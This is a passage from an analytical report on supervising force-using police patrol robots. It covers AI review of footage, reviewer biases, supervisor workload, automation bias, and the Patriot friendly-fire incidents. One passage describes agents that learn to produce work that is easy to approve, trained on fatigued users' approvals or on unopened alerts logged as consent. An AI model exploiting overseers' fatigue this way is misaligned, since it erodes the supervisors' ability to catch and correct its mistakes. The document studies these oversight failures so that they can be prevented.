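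*Artificial intelligence in police research* reports an encouraging but narrow test of such software. It ran an AI program on video that human observers had already coded, from a randomised trial of de-escalation training, and all five of the program's measures correlated with the human coding. A program can correlate with human coding across many encounters and still make serious mistakes about particular ones. Arnold Ventures' *A Process and Outcome Evaluation of Automated Body-Worn Camera Review Technology* describes a randomised trial of Truleo in three Arizona agencies, whose outcomes include what officers and supervisors think of the system. *Putting Police Body-Worn Camera Footage to Work*, a civil-liberties evaluation of the same product, asks for independent tests of its claimed benefits. A department with force-equipped robots would need to know what share of wrongful uses of force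 the software misses, which is a different measure from any of these.

Large-scale analysis of recordings can find patterns that a review of uses of force would miss. Scientific American's *AI Analysis of Body Camera Videos Offers a Data-Driven Approach* describes research that found racial differences in how officers treated drivers during traffic stops. Such differences can exist even if no single stop looks wrong. A department could check its robots' logs for similar differences by comparing how long the robots follow people of different races, or how close they come before giving a warning.

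Whether mistakes are found also depends on who searches the recordings. MIT Technology Review's *AI was supposed to make police bodycams better. What happened?* (2024) describes a Wisconsin defence lawyer who asked for footage connected to an investigation and received 40 hours of it. The police already had these recordings, but it was the defence that, with some help from AI, found evidence in them about the lead investigator's conduct and asked the court to dismiss the case.

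### Software that watches several robots

*Designing Multi-Robot Ground Video Sensemaking with Public Safety Professionals* (Zhou, Park and colleagues, 2026) is the closest study to the problem of reviewing recordings from a fleet of robots. The researchers worked with six police agencies and first asked five officers what a patrol robot should report. Starting from 13,234 campus crime records and ten existing video collections, they arrived at 38 types of event, ranging from arson and shootings to jaywalking and propping a door open.

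The researchers then drove one remote-controlled robot along ten campus routes, once by day and once by night, while 22 student actors staged robberies, fights, falls and other events. The 20 videos total 470 minutes and simulate ten robots patrolling at the same time. According to the paper, six of the 38 event types, including burglary and explosion, never occur in them. A person holding a weapon appears four times, so the videos provide little evidence of how well software recognises weapons.

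The team built a system called MRVS around Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. It draws boxes around people and vehicles, gives the model the list of event types, and prompts it for a label, an explanation and a confidence rating of high, medium or low. To test the system, the team cut the videos into 30-second segments, and three people labelled each one. 379 segments contained an event and 804 did not.

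MRVS flagged 66.3 per cent of the segments with an event (its recall), but only 47.3 per cent of its flags were correct (its precision). Gemini 2.0 without the additions had a higher precision, 69.6 per cent, but found only 35.9 per cent of the events. The researchers chose to accept more false alarms so that the system would miss fewer events, because an officer can dismiss a false alarm but is not alerted to a missed event.

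Events filled almost a third of the test segments, far more than on a real patrol. The day and night results imply that MRVS flagged about 34 per cent of the segments in which nothing had happened. A new segment begins every 25 seconds, so a seven-hour patrol contains about a thousand. If one of them shows a real event, a system with that error rate would also produce more than 300 false alarms per robot that night. Gemini 2.0 is old by the standards of late 2026, and a newer model would probably do much better, but even a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent would mean ten false alarms a night per robot, or a thousand for a fleet of a hundred.

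All nine officers who tried the system felt that it saved work compared with watching everything. One had described the usual method as looking for 15 seconds of video in three or four hours of footage, afraid to blink. Six said they could dismiss many false alarms at a glance because each alert came with a picture. Still, they worried about having to check too many false alarms, and some feared trouble in court if they relied too heavily on clips an AI had picked out. They also noticed that many of the events the system missed were small, brief, badly lit or near the edge of the frame, as a phone in a man's hand at night might be.

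One detective said that when the system's confidence was high he could "rely more on the detection and just validate". That is dangerous unless the ratings are accurate, and they were the model's own description of its confidence. Zhou and colleagues recorded the officers' opinions but did not count how many of the system's mistakes the officers caught. The list of 38 events also does not include force or unjustified stops by the police or the robot. Police use MRVS to watch the public, so a department that wanted to supervise its robots would have to write a second list.

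### An invented month

Suppose a fleet uses force 300 times in a month, and 6 of those uses are wrongful. Reviewers who watch the recordings recognise 70 per cent of the wrongful uses and mistakenly flag 5 per cent of the justified ones.

If reviewers watch every recording, they should find 6 × 0.70 = 4.2 of the wrongful uses of force. They will also flag 294 × 0.05 = 14.7 of the sound ones. Only about 4 of the roughly 19 flagged cases will be wrongful, so the department should treat a flag as a reason to investigate and not as a finding.

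If reviewers check a random 10 per cent of the recordings and recognise 70 per cent of the wrongful uses of force in them, they have a 7 per cent chance of finding any given wrongful use. The chance that they miss all six is 0.93⁶, or about 65 per cent, so they have about a 35 per cent chance of finding at least one.

The table also includes the other two methods, which need further assumptions. The assumptions are that two of the six people whom robots wrongly sprayed complain, as do ten of those sprayed lawfully, and that the software flags two-thirds of the wrongful uses and a third of the lawful ones. That is roughly how well MRVS did at a different and probably easier task.

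| What reviewers watch | Records | Wrongful uses found | Sound uses wrongly flagged | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every use of force | 300 | 4.2 | 14.7 | 99.9% |
| Random 10% | 30 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 35% |
| Complaints | 12 | 1.4 | 0.5 | 91% |
| Software flags | 102 | 2.8 | 4.9 | 99% |

Complaints look very efficient here only because of the assumption that a third of the people wronged will complain. If nobody does, the row falls to zero. The random sample looks worst, but its chance of exposing at least one wrongful use grows with time and exceeds 99 per cent over twelve such months. Reviewers would still find only about 5 of the 72 wrongful uses.

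Finding one mistake helps more with robots than with officers. If the reviewer sees that the software took a wet phone for a knife, an engineer can search every log for similar scores in the rain and may find the cases that the sample missed. But similar mistakes can also be missed together. The table treats the reviewer's chance of recognizing each mistake as independent, but if all six look alike, a reviewer who accepts the software's judgment in the first case may accept it in the other five. The true chance of missing all six would then be higher than the table suggests.

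### Viewers who see different things

The 70 per cent figure is an assumption, and it depends on there being a right answer for the reviewer to recognise. Experiments with police video suggest that people often disagree about what they have seen.

The best-known study concerns *Scott v. Harris* (2007), in which an officer ended a car chase by ramming a speeding driver's car, leaving him paralysed. The Supreme Court held that, given the video, no reasonable jury could doubt the danger the driver had posed, and it put the video on its website. In *Whose Eyes Are You Going to Believe?*, Kahan, Hoffman and Braman (2009) showed about six minutes of footage to some 1,350 American adults, gave them the undisputed facts and asked them to judge as jurors.

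About 75 per cent of viewers agreed that the danger justified deadly force, but agreement varied between groups. On a scale from 1 to 6, where 6 meant strong agreement, white viewers averaged 4.55 and Black viewers 3.51. Democrats, liberals and people with egalitarian values were also less willing to side with the officer. Viewers disagreed more about how dangerous the driving was and whether the chase was worth the risk than about where the cars were. A robot's log can establish that a man stood 2.8 metres away, but reviewers must still judge whether a man with a crowbar at that distance was dangerous enough to spray. If a department recruits only retired officers as reviewers, they may agree with one another and mistake this for accuracy.

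Sommers (2016), in *Will Putting Cameras on Police Reduce Polarization?*, later found similar effects on plainer facts. The study analysed the reactions of 1,361 people to three clips of real police encounters. How closely viewers identified with the police affected their answers about whether a weapon was present and whether the officer used force. In a second experiment, with 246 participants according to Jacobs in *The Camera Lies*, some people watched a video and others read one of three kinds of written account. The video did not clearly reduce the influence of people's attitudes, and it made those who identified strongly with the police more confident.

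Reviewers' judgments can also depend on what they believe about whoever used force. *Female police officers' use of force seen as more justified*, from ASU News, reports an experiment in which 452 people watched the same video but received different information about the officer. Those who believed the officer was a man were more inclined to attribute the force to aggressiveness or emotion. Similarly, a reviewer who thinks machines are neutral might excuse a robot for force that would look brutal from an officer, while one who distrusts robots might judge them more harshly than officers. Either bias would distort the comparison with human officers on which the case for autonomy depends.

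### Slow motion and the robot's point of view

A confrontation may last three seconds, so reviewers will want to slow the recording down. In *Slow Motion Increased Perceived Intent* (2016), Eugene Caruso, Burns and Converse showed people footage of a murder, recorded by a surveillance camera, or of violent contact in American football, at either normal or reduced speed. Across four experiments with 1,610 participants, slow motion could make an action look more intentional, partly because viewers felt that the person had had more time to act. Chicago Booth Review's *Slow-Motion Video Makes Juries More Likely to Convict* (2016) reports a simulation based on one of these experiments. Out of 1,000 juries, 39 would have begun deliberating unanimously ready to convict after watching at normal speed, compared with 150 after slow motion. Telling viewers how much time had passed reduced the effect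 but did not remove it. In four more experiments, with 2,737 people, showing viewers both speeds also reduced the effect without removing it.

Studies of how slow motion affects football referees have had mixed results. In *The impact of video speed on the decision-making process of sports officials*, slow motion raised the odds that referees would choose a more severe punishment. Mather and Breivik (2020), in *Is the perception of intent by association football officials influenced*, found no consistent bias among 80 elite English officials who judged 60 incidents. The officials called the contact deliberate 53.8 per cent of the time in slow motion and 56.3 per cent at normal speed, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They also distinguished more sharply between yellow-card and red-card offences in slow motion. Training and long experience may protect reviewers from bias, which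 is a reason to employ specialists, although judging a tackle differs from judging a threat.

With a robot's footage, the bias would mostly affect how reviewers judge the people in the picture. At quarter speed, a man who flings up his arm in surprise may seem to be raising it on purpose, which makes the spray look justified. A supervisor who had four seconds to press a stop button may appear to have had plenty of time. Reviewers could use slow motion to check what was in the man's hand and when the valve opened, and normal speed to judge what he or the supervisor meant to do.

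The position of the camera can also change how people judge an action. *Body camera footage leads to lower judgments of intent* (Turner, Caruso and colleagues, 2019) reports eight experiments comparing body cameras, which film from the wearer's viewpoint, with dashboard cameras, which film the officer from outside. In the first, 250 people watched real police incidents. Those who saw body-camera footage rated the officers' actions as less intentional (5.10 against 5.61 for dashboard footage), blamed the officers less and recommended lighter punishment.

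The most likely explanation is that body-camera footage barely shows the person who is acting. When 308 people watched someone do something obviously deliberate, such as kicking over a bin, their average rating of intent was 4.97 if the camera hid the person's body. The rating rose to 6.46 if an arm or a leg was visible, about the same as the 6.40 for a third-person view. In the last experiment, 203 people eligible for jury duty in Illinois read a police report, and some also watched a video of the incident. Of those who saw the body-camera version, 48.6 per cent would have indicted the officer for assault, compared with 70.6 per cent for the dashboard version and 73.4 per cent for the report alone. The report-only group did not fully fit the pattern, because they thought the act least intentional but were the most willing to indict.

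A patrol robot films from its own viewpoint and seldom appears in its own footage. The reviewer sees a man coming closer, but not the 60-kilogram machine that has just rolled up to him with its nozzle raised. The robot's intent is irrelevant under American law, but the lower ratings of blame and fewer indictments found by Turner and colleagues suggest that its conduct could look milder than it was. They tested only human actors, so applying their results to robots is an extrapolation.

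### Mistakes so rare that people stop expecting them

In the invented month, 98 per cent of the records are sound, and people are bad at finding things that rarely appear. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes a 2005 study by Wolfe and colleagues in which people looked through a series of images and reported whether each contained a target. They missed 7 per cent of targets when half the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only 1 per cent did. Other researchers have since found the same effect with moving images, driving hazards, baggage scans and mammograms.

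*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 results from 29 publications. (The first author is Vincent Caruso, not the Caruso of the slow-motion experiments.) When targets were rare, people's ability to tell them from everything else hardly changed, but people became much more reluctant to say that a target was present, by 1.8 standard deviations. Professionals such as radiologists and baggage screeners showed no reliable difference from novices. The true effect may be smaller, because larger studies tended to find smaller shifts, which may mean that some weak results were never published.

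Attention also wanders. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10 or 50 per cent of images. They traced most misses of the rare targets to moments when participants were thinking about something else.

These results apply most directly to someone who scans hours of patrol footage or clicks through a long list of software alerts. Someone who spends half an hour on a single use of force, with the log open, is sorting cases into wrongful and sound, and their judgement can drift the other way. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which people classified items one at a time without learning whether they were right. As one category became rare, they stretched it to include milder examples. A reviewer who has seen only sound records for weeks might therefore start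 flagging trivial departures from policy. When people got feedback after every item, they instead became more reluctant to report the rare category. The department can't assume that the 70 and 5 per cent figures will stay the same, so it has to measure them.

### Making reviewers more reliable

A second reviewer is the most obvious safeguard. If two people judge every record without consulting each other, and the department investigates whenever either objects, the share of wrongful uses it finds rises from 70 to 91 per cent (1 − 0.3²), or 5.5 of the 6. False flags nearly double, from 14.7 to about 28.7. If the department investigates only when both object, it finds just 2.9 of the 6 but wrongly flags fewer than one sound use.

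These figures depend on the reviewers making different mistakes. If a blurred image misleads one, it will probably mislead the other, and the second review then adds work without much information. At half an hour a record, a second review would raise the month's work from 150 hours to 300. Search experiments have had mixed results on whether a second person helps. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* notes that in the failed attempt by Wolfe's group, the two people worked together, which gives one a chance to sway the other. The findings of Kahan, Hoffman and Braman suggest choosing pairs with different backgrounds, such as a former officer and a civilian from the neighbourhood, and sending their disagreements to a third person.

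Hiding the machine's verdict at first should also help. In an experiment by Jones et al. (2017), people read an officer's report containing misleading information, and even those who also watched the body-camera footage reached conclusions that fitted the report. A log entry reading "knife 0.83" could have the same effect, strengthened by automation bias. The reviewer could instead watch the raw video up to the moment of the decision, write down what the man seemed to be holding and whether force was necessary, and only then see the robot's labels and what happened next. The experiment did not test this order, so the benefit is an inference. Hiding the labels achieves little if the reviewer knows that software flagged the record as suspicious. Mixing in some records that it did not flag would solve this.

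Interviewers may still want the log early, as the investigators of the staged exoskeleton accident did. One person can judge the footage without seeing the log while another uses the log to prepare the interviews.

Adding test cases with known mistakes would make mistakes less rare in the recordings that reviewers watch. Airports already use this method by adding fake guns and explosives to scans of real bags. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested it with 102 students who searched for a letter T among Ls. Only 10 per cent of the ordinary images contained a T. When the researchers added 50 images with a known T and told the students afterwards where it was, the students found more of the ordinary Ts, and false alarms stayed at about 2 per cent or lower. In a second experiment, the target could be a T or an O, and the improvement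 for each letter depended on how often the planted images contained it. If the department planted only cases involving phones that look like knives, reviewers might therefore get no better at noticing that a robot drove too close. The department would need actors to stage many kinds of wrongful force, including threats and bad stops.

Test cases also measure the reviewers. If they recognise 35 of 50 planted wrongful uses, their rate is about 70 per cent, give or take 13 points. Planted sound cases give the rate of false flags in the same way. The department can then correct its raw figures. In the invented month, full review flags 18.9 of 300 records, or 6.3 per cent, three times the true share of wrongful uses. The correction subtracts the false-flag rate and divides by the difference between the two rates:

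(6.3% − 5%) ÷ (70% − 5%) = 2%

The formula gives the right answer only if the false-flag rate is accurate. If reviewers actually flag 6 per cent of sound uses but the department believes the rate is 5 per cent, the formula gives 3.5 per cent. A department that wants to compare its robots with its officers therefore needs many planted sound cases, and should have the same reviewers check both groups' recordings.

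A robot doesn't appear in its own video, so footage from outside it would help reviewers. *The eyes have it* (2024) cites work from 2019 in which adding a third-person view to body-camera footage reduced viewers' bias in some circumstances. However, Korva, Bennell and colleagues (2022), in *What do you see?*, found that people's existing views of the police influenced how they interpreted certain camera angles, but not the body-camera angle. Reviewers should probably see both the robot's video and the outside footage, in an order that varies from case to case.

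A car park's fixed cameras or a second robot could supply the extra view if the clocks match. The officers who worked with Zhou's team found it hard to follow several videos at once, so the reviewer would do better with one synchronised timeline than with separate screens. The extra angle can show how fast the robot approached and whether the man had room to leave. But if both cameras recorded only a dark shape in his hand, the reviewer still won't know whether it was a phone.

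## Whether a live supervisor can stop a mistake in time

A supervisor watching live can't pause the video to make out the object in a man's hand, as a later reviewer can, but she may still be able to stop the robot from spraying him. Under veto supervision, she must notice that the robot is about to act, understand what is happening in front of it, decide that it is wrong, and press stop early enough for the command to arrive in time. If she managed each of these four steps nine times in ten, she would prevent about two-thirds of the mistakes (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66).

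Radio delay also shortens the time a supervisor has to stop a mistake. In the earlier example of the phone taken for a knife, it cut her four seconds to 3.5, and she pressed stop too late, after 3.8. Requiring prior approval removes this problem because the robot waits for her answer, but she still has to understand the scene and be willing to overrule it.

### One supervisor and 20 robots

Suppose one supervisor watches 20 robots, and each raises 3 alerts an hour. Most alerts are about an open gate or a stranger near a fence, but a few mean that the robot is about to use force. She needs an average of 45 seconds to deal with each alert. The 60 alerts therefore take 45 minutes of every hour, so she is busy 75 per cent of the time.

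A quarter of her time is free, which sounds like enough. But alerts don't wait for her free moments, and a standard queueing model shows how often they pile up. It assumes that alerts arrive at random and independently of each other, that most take less than the average time to handle while a few take much longer (an exponential distribution), and that she answers them in order without dropping any. The probability that an alert waits longer than t seconds before she opens it is then:

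P(wait > t) = ρe^(−(μ−λ)t)

Here λ is the rate at which alerts arrive (1/60 per second), μ is the rate at which the supervisor can handle them (1/45 per second), and ρ is λ/μ, the share of time she is busy. The probability that an alert waits more than 10 seconds for her attention is 0.75 × e^(−0.056), or about 71 per cent. If the robots spray 10 seconds after an alert unless she objects, they will usually spray before she has looked at it.

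| Robots per supervisor | Share of time busy | Alerts waiting over 10 seconds | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 75% | 71% | 135 seconds |
| 10 | 37.5% | 33% | 27 seconds |
| 5 | 19% | 16% | 10 seconds |
| 2 | 7.5% | 6% | 4 seconds |

Halving the fleet cuts the average wait by four-fifths. The 71 per cent figure depends little on the assumption about handling times, since it would fall only to 70 per cent if every alert took exactly 45 seconds. The assumption that alerts are independent is more doubtful. When a bar closes or a fight breaks out, several robots may send alerts at once, and the waits will be longer than those in the table. The table also leaves out the time the supervisor needs to look and decide after opening an alert.

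The console could put spray alerts at the front of the queue. If the supervisor finishes her current alert first, about 60 per cent of spray alerts will still wait longer than 10 seconds (0.75 × e^(−10/45)). If she switches to the spray alert immediately, she still has to make sense of an unfamiliar car park before the countdown ends.

The robots' default setting determines what happens when the supervisor doesn't reach an alert in time. The 20 robots raise 480 alerts over an eight-hour shift. Suppose one alert in a hundred warns that a robot is about to spray someone, and she takes alerts in order. If the robots spray unless she stops them, three or four people a shift will be sprayed before she sees the alert. If the robots do nothing until she answers, none of those people will be sprayed without her approval, but anyone who needs protection will also have to wait for her.

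### Accepting the machine's answer

Reaching the alert in time doesn't help if the supervisor accepts the label on her screen without checking it. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested how readily 9,000 adults in nine countries defer to a machine. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's. In most rounds, an adviser then suggested an answer, and participants could change theirs. The experiment presented the adviser as either an AI or a human analyst, and varied at random whether the advice was right.

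Participants changed their answer 23 per cent of the time. When the adviser was an AI, the rate was 19 per cent among those least familiar with the technology, peaked at 29 per cent among those with some familiarity, and fell to 22 per cent among the most familiar. A little knowledge of AI may therefore make a supervisor more trusting. Switching was sometimes the right decision, so these figures are not error rates.

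Skill also mattered. People who got every practice image wrong switched to the AI's answer more than 25 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for those who got every one right. Supervisors who lose skill through lack of practice may also become more likely to defer to the AI.

A newer experiment gives some reason for optimism. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 civilians of similar age and education who had done the same task in the earlier survey. On the easier images, where participants could check the advice for themselves, the cadets followed wrong AI advice an estimated 8.3 per cent of the time, against 18.2 per cent for the civilians, after adjusting for differences such as sex, knowledge of AI and practice scores. The cadets also took more notice of how thoroughly the adviser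 had been tested, while the civilians barely distinguished between a well-tested adviser and one still in training.

Military training could explain the gap, but the experiment can't establish that, because the cadets had also chosen a military career and took part in 2025, three years after the civilians. The cadets still followed wrong advice about one time in twelve.

A robot's supervisor would probably do worse than participants in either experiment. The participants committed to an answer before seeing the advice, whereas the supervisor's console shows the word "KNIFE" from the start. They also knew they would have to make a decision. The task could not test errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the system has raised no alarm. For example, a robot might trap a woman against a wall without sending an alert, and its supervisor might never look at its camera.

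People can also trust a machine too little. Both cadets and civilians failed to follow correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials, though Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that some participants may simply have been confident in their first answer. They cite the USS Vincennes, the warship in Arkin's example, as a case of this error. By their account, the ship's combat system correctly identified the Iranian airliner as civilian, but the crew rejected its identification. A supervisor who distrusts her robots might stop one that is protecting someone.

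### The irony of automation

Automation usually leaves people with the cases that the software can't handle. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge identified a problem with this that she called an irony of automation. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) explains the irony: the more an automated system can do, the more its operator's skills and awareness decline. The operator is then least prepared to step in when it matters most.

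An operator who drives a robot through ten confrontations a week learns how drunk people move and what a phone looks like through a wet camera lens. If the robot starts handling nine of the ten by itself, she gets a tenth of the practice, and the one she still handles is likely to be the most unusual.

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who has worked with air-defence systems for more than 35 years, writes in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that people find it very difficult to stay alert for long periods when nothing unusual happens. This limits the benefit of giving each supervisor fewer robots. A supervisor with two robots reaches 94 per cent of alerts within 10 seconds, but she has no alert to deal with for more than 90 per cent of her shift, so she may be thinking about something else when an important one arrives.

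### The Patriot shootings of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air-defence missiles shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. Patriot's two modes closely match the arrangements for supervising robots. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only if an operator authorises it, and in automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it.

The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on 22 March. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a symbol on the Patriot crew's radar display indicated that an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, was coming straight at them. Their equipment sent the aircraft a radio identification request but got no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired at the aircraft.

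The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault, probably a power failure that gave the two airmen no warning. The missile battery had not loaded the codes for a second kind of identification signal that could have helped. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew knew little about what else was in the sky. Its software defined an anti-radiation missile broadly enough to include a Tornado beginning its descent.

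The Patriot crew noticed the alert and acted in time, but they did not understand what they were looking at and had little reason to doubt the system. The Army had trained them to react quickly and trust it. The British inquiry concluded that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. The American Forces Press Service (2004) reported that American investigators found no negligence by the crew.

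The second shooting happened despite a new safeguard. After the Tornado was shot down, units put their launchers on standby so that commanders could check again before anything fired. Radar interference then created a false ballistic missile on the display. The officer directing the batteries ordered them to make their launchers ready, intending only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so making the launchers ready allowed the system to fire. The interceptor found no ballistic missile and homed in on a US Navy F-18.

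Hawley says that the officer either did not know the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure. A robot's console could lead a supervisor to make the same kind of mistake. If a supervisor pauses a robot during a countdown and later presses "resume" to let it drive on, the software might also resume the spray.

Patriot also worked as intended against ballistic missiles. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, it engaged nine Iraqi missiles, eight successfully and the ninth probably so. The panel traced part of the problem to using Patriot in a setting it wasn't designed for. Engineers had designed it to operate largely automatically against heavy missile attacks, but in Iraq friendly aircraft made 41,000 flights, more than 4,000 for each missile engaged. With so many friendly flights, even a tiny error rate could produce a disaster.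 A patrol robot works in a similar setting, because almost everyone it meets is harmless.

*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) traces the operators' trust in the system to decisions made years earlier. Tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft, but the training relied on rote drills and did not cover this. The Army also put inexperienced people in key positions. Hawley had warned about automatic mode in 1992, so he has some stake in this explanation, but the British inquiry and the Defense Science Board also criticised the emphasis on trusting the system.

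Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes an Army briefing, according to which officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years and some of the skills they needed to follow the wider situation had "atrophied". Narrow training, not automation alone, caused this, but a supervisor who practises responding only to standard alerts could lose the same skills.

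The general who asked Hawley to investigate described the work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". A robot's supervisor might have only a few seconds to stop a mistake.

### Lessons from office software

Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that supervising AI agents, programs that carry out many steps by themselves, weakens the abilities that supervision requires. People who use agents to write code must keep approving requests, and after a while they stop reading them closely. Experienced programmers start to assume that an agent will do what its plan says, or that code is correct because it passed a test. They also become less familiar with the code and find its faults harder to fix.

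Mitchell and colleagues reject the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine only returns pages to judge, while an agent takes actions that someone must follow as they happen, and that agents are improving too quickly for people to catch up. The evidence for lasting mental decline is still thin, since it includes early studies and programmers' accounts of their own experience. The evidence that people stop checking is stronger, and the Patriot inquiries found something similar in a very different setting.

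Some of this applies less to robots. A coding agent can produce pages of dense text, while a robot's supervisor may need only one clear picture to see that a suspected knife is a phone. But she has less time to decide than a programmer, who can leave a request unanswered over lunch. A programmer can also often undo a bad change, whereas nobody can undo pepper-spraying someone.

Approval fatigue should carry over most directly to the supervision of robots that use force. If 99 of every 100 alerts are trivial, a supervisor learns that clearing them quickly is nearly always right. Skill loss should carry over too, though nobody seems to have measured it in people who supervise police robots.

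Mitchell and colleagues also describe a feedback loop that could be worse under veto supervision. If developers train an agent on its users' approvals, and tired users approve almost anything, the agent may learn to produce work that looks easy to approve. A robot's log might record silence and approval the same way. If a supervisor oversees 20 robots with a 10-second countdown, the manufacturer could count hundreds of alerts she never opened as her approvals and train the next version on them. The log should record both whether she opened the alert and whether she pressed stop.

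### When approval becomes a formality

The Bullfrog is an American gun turret that Allen Control Systems makes and sells for shooting down drones. Its software detects, identifies and tracks a target and aims a machine gun at it, leaving the operator only to decide whether to approve the shot. The US Marine Corps chose the turret for its mobile air defences in July 2026, according to Military Times' *US Marine Corps turns to AI-powered Bullfrog as drone threats expand* (2026). TechSpot reports that company footage also shows it switching from aerial to ground targets.

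TechSpot argues that the final button press means little when AI has already selected, tracked and recommended the target. The company replied that its Bullfrog turret can identify and target people but can't engage them without human oversight. It says the turret has "robust software protections against the fully autonomous engagement of designated targets". Janes, a defence publisher, instead describes the turret as fully autonomous with a human "on the loop", which usually means that someone watches and can intervene.

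The company's reply covers whether the gun can fire without a person, but not how well that person can judge the target. An operator who can see that the target is a drone makes a real decision, even if it takes one second, but one who sees only a box labelled "hostile" is mostly confirming the software's classification. An inspector assessing a police robot should ask what the supervisor could see apart from the label, and how often she has refused to approve the use of force.

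Green (2021) argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. He examined 41 laws, policies and official documents and found that they rely on people to catch algorithms' mistakes, although most research suggests that people do this badly. Police in London, for example, judged three times as many matches from a live facial-recognition system to be correct as actually were. Explanations of an algorithm's answer often don't help, and can make people trust wrong answers more.

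In Green's view, such rules reassure the public that a flawed system is safe to use. An agency can then adopt a tool that it would never trust to work unsupervised, and a front-line worker takes the blame when it fails. If a police department didn't trust a robot to recognise knives, adding a supervisor who had four seconds to act and 19 other robots to watch would make the purchase easier to defend without making the robot much safer.

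Supervision sometimes works. Green cites child-welfare staff in Pennsylvania who overrode many of an algorithm's errors, and the West Point cadets resisted most of the wrong advice. Much of Green's evidence also concerns predictions that nobody can check on the spot, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, whereas a supervisor with a good camera can check whether a man is holding a phone. But these exceptions support Green's proposal to make an agency show, with evidence, that its algorithm is suitable and that people can supervise it effectively. The public would then have to review and approve the agency's case before it could use the system.

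Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires effective oversight of high-risk systems, not just a human in the loop. According to a summary by Mitchell and colleagues, the people in charge must be able to watch for anomalies, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the system's output and override it. The article belongs to the same group of duties as the Act's logging rule, so it should also apply to police systems from December 2027. As with that rule, it is unclear which robots count as high-risk.

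Mitchell and colleagues complain that such frameworks barely address whether people can realistically do all this each time they must decide. A supervisor with 20 robots could have the right training and a working stop button and still miss most of the countdowns. A regulator checking whether her supervision was "effective" would ask for her waiting times and the share of planted mistakes she stopped.

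### What could make a veto work

Limiting the number of robots per supervisor is the most direct remedy, but how a department divides the work also matters. If two supervisors take 10 robots each, 33 per cent of alerts wait longer than 10 seconds. If they share all 20 and whoever is free takes the next alert, 15 per cent wait that long, and adding a third supervisor cuts this to about 3 per cent. Sharing also keeps each supervisor busier than splitting the fleet into tiny groups would, as long as the department doesn't overstaff the room, but supervisors will know each site less well.

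Drills with planted errors would show whether supervisors notice mistakes, much as test cases do for reviewers. Mitchell and colleagues suggest treating a missed error as a signal that someone needs a break or more training. A robot's console might show a staged recording of a man with a phone, labelled "KNIFE", and measure how quickly the supervisor presses stop. But adding three planted alerts an hour to the single supervisor's 60 would raise the average wait from 135 to 167 seconds, so the department should run these drills when extra staff are on duty.

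The drills also need variety. After the shootings, the Army taught Patriot crews to question the system's classifications and included situations like those in Iraq in their training. Hawley reports that similar incidents still occurred in later tests, especially when events departed from the script. The Defense Science Board had recommended confusing scenarios with "unbriefed surprises". In drills for robot supervisors, these might include a frozen camera or two men who each say the other is the attacker.

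Breaks and rotation should help supervisors stay attentive. Mitchell and colleagues propose moving people between tasks, or between automated and unaided versions of the same task. A supervisor could spend one day a week driving a robot by remote control, which would keep up the skills she needs when the software fails. This kind of rotation differs from the reassignments Hawley complains about, in which the Army moved Patriot crews to new jobs before they had become truly proficient.

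Of these measures, only withholding force when nobody answers protects a person even if the supervisor is asleep. It doesn't protect him from a supervisor who approves the spray without thinking. It can also tempt a department to hire too few supervisors, because an overloaded control room no longer causes wrongful sprayings that anyone would notice.

Waiting for a supervisor's approval can harm people who need help. The Air Force accepted such a risk after the F-18 was lost, when it barred Patriot units from firing without its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. Hawley notes that ballistic missiles often leave too little time to get authorisation, so the rule in effect removed Patriot from combat. He adds that, luckily, no more ballistic missiles came for Patriot to engage.

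A department can't count on similar luck. If a man is hitting someone with a crowbar every two seconds, a 10-second wait means five more blows, and the average wait for the single supervisor is more than two minutes. School-drone pilots aim to reach an attacker within 15 seconds for the same reason. The robot can sound a siren, turn on its lights and call the police without approval, which may make the man stop. If he doesn't, the victim has to wait for a supervisor, so a department that withholds force by default needs enough supervisors to answer within seconds.

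## Who answers when the machine is wrong

If a robot sprays a man because its software mistook his phone for a knife, he will want to know why. He may also want someone blamed, his medical bills paid and the fault corrected before it happens again. These four demands can fall on different people. The engineer who can explain the error may have done careful work, and a city may have to pay for the injury even if nobody was at fault.

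*Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), a paper on people working with swarms of robots in emergencies, describes four ways accountability can fail. There may be nobody who deserves blame, nobody who can explain the decision, no explanation to citizens from public bodies, or nobody who was aware, able or motivated enough to prevent the harm. Philosophers have argued mostly about blame. The paper's list does not include payment, which is the easiest form of accountability to arrange because a law can make people pay without blaming them.

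### The responsibility gap

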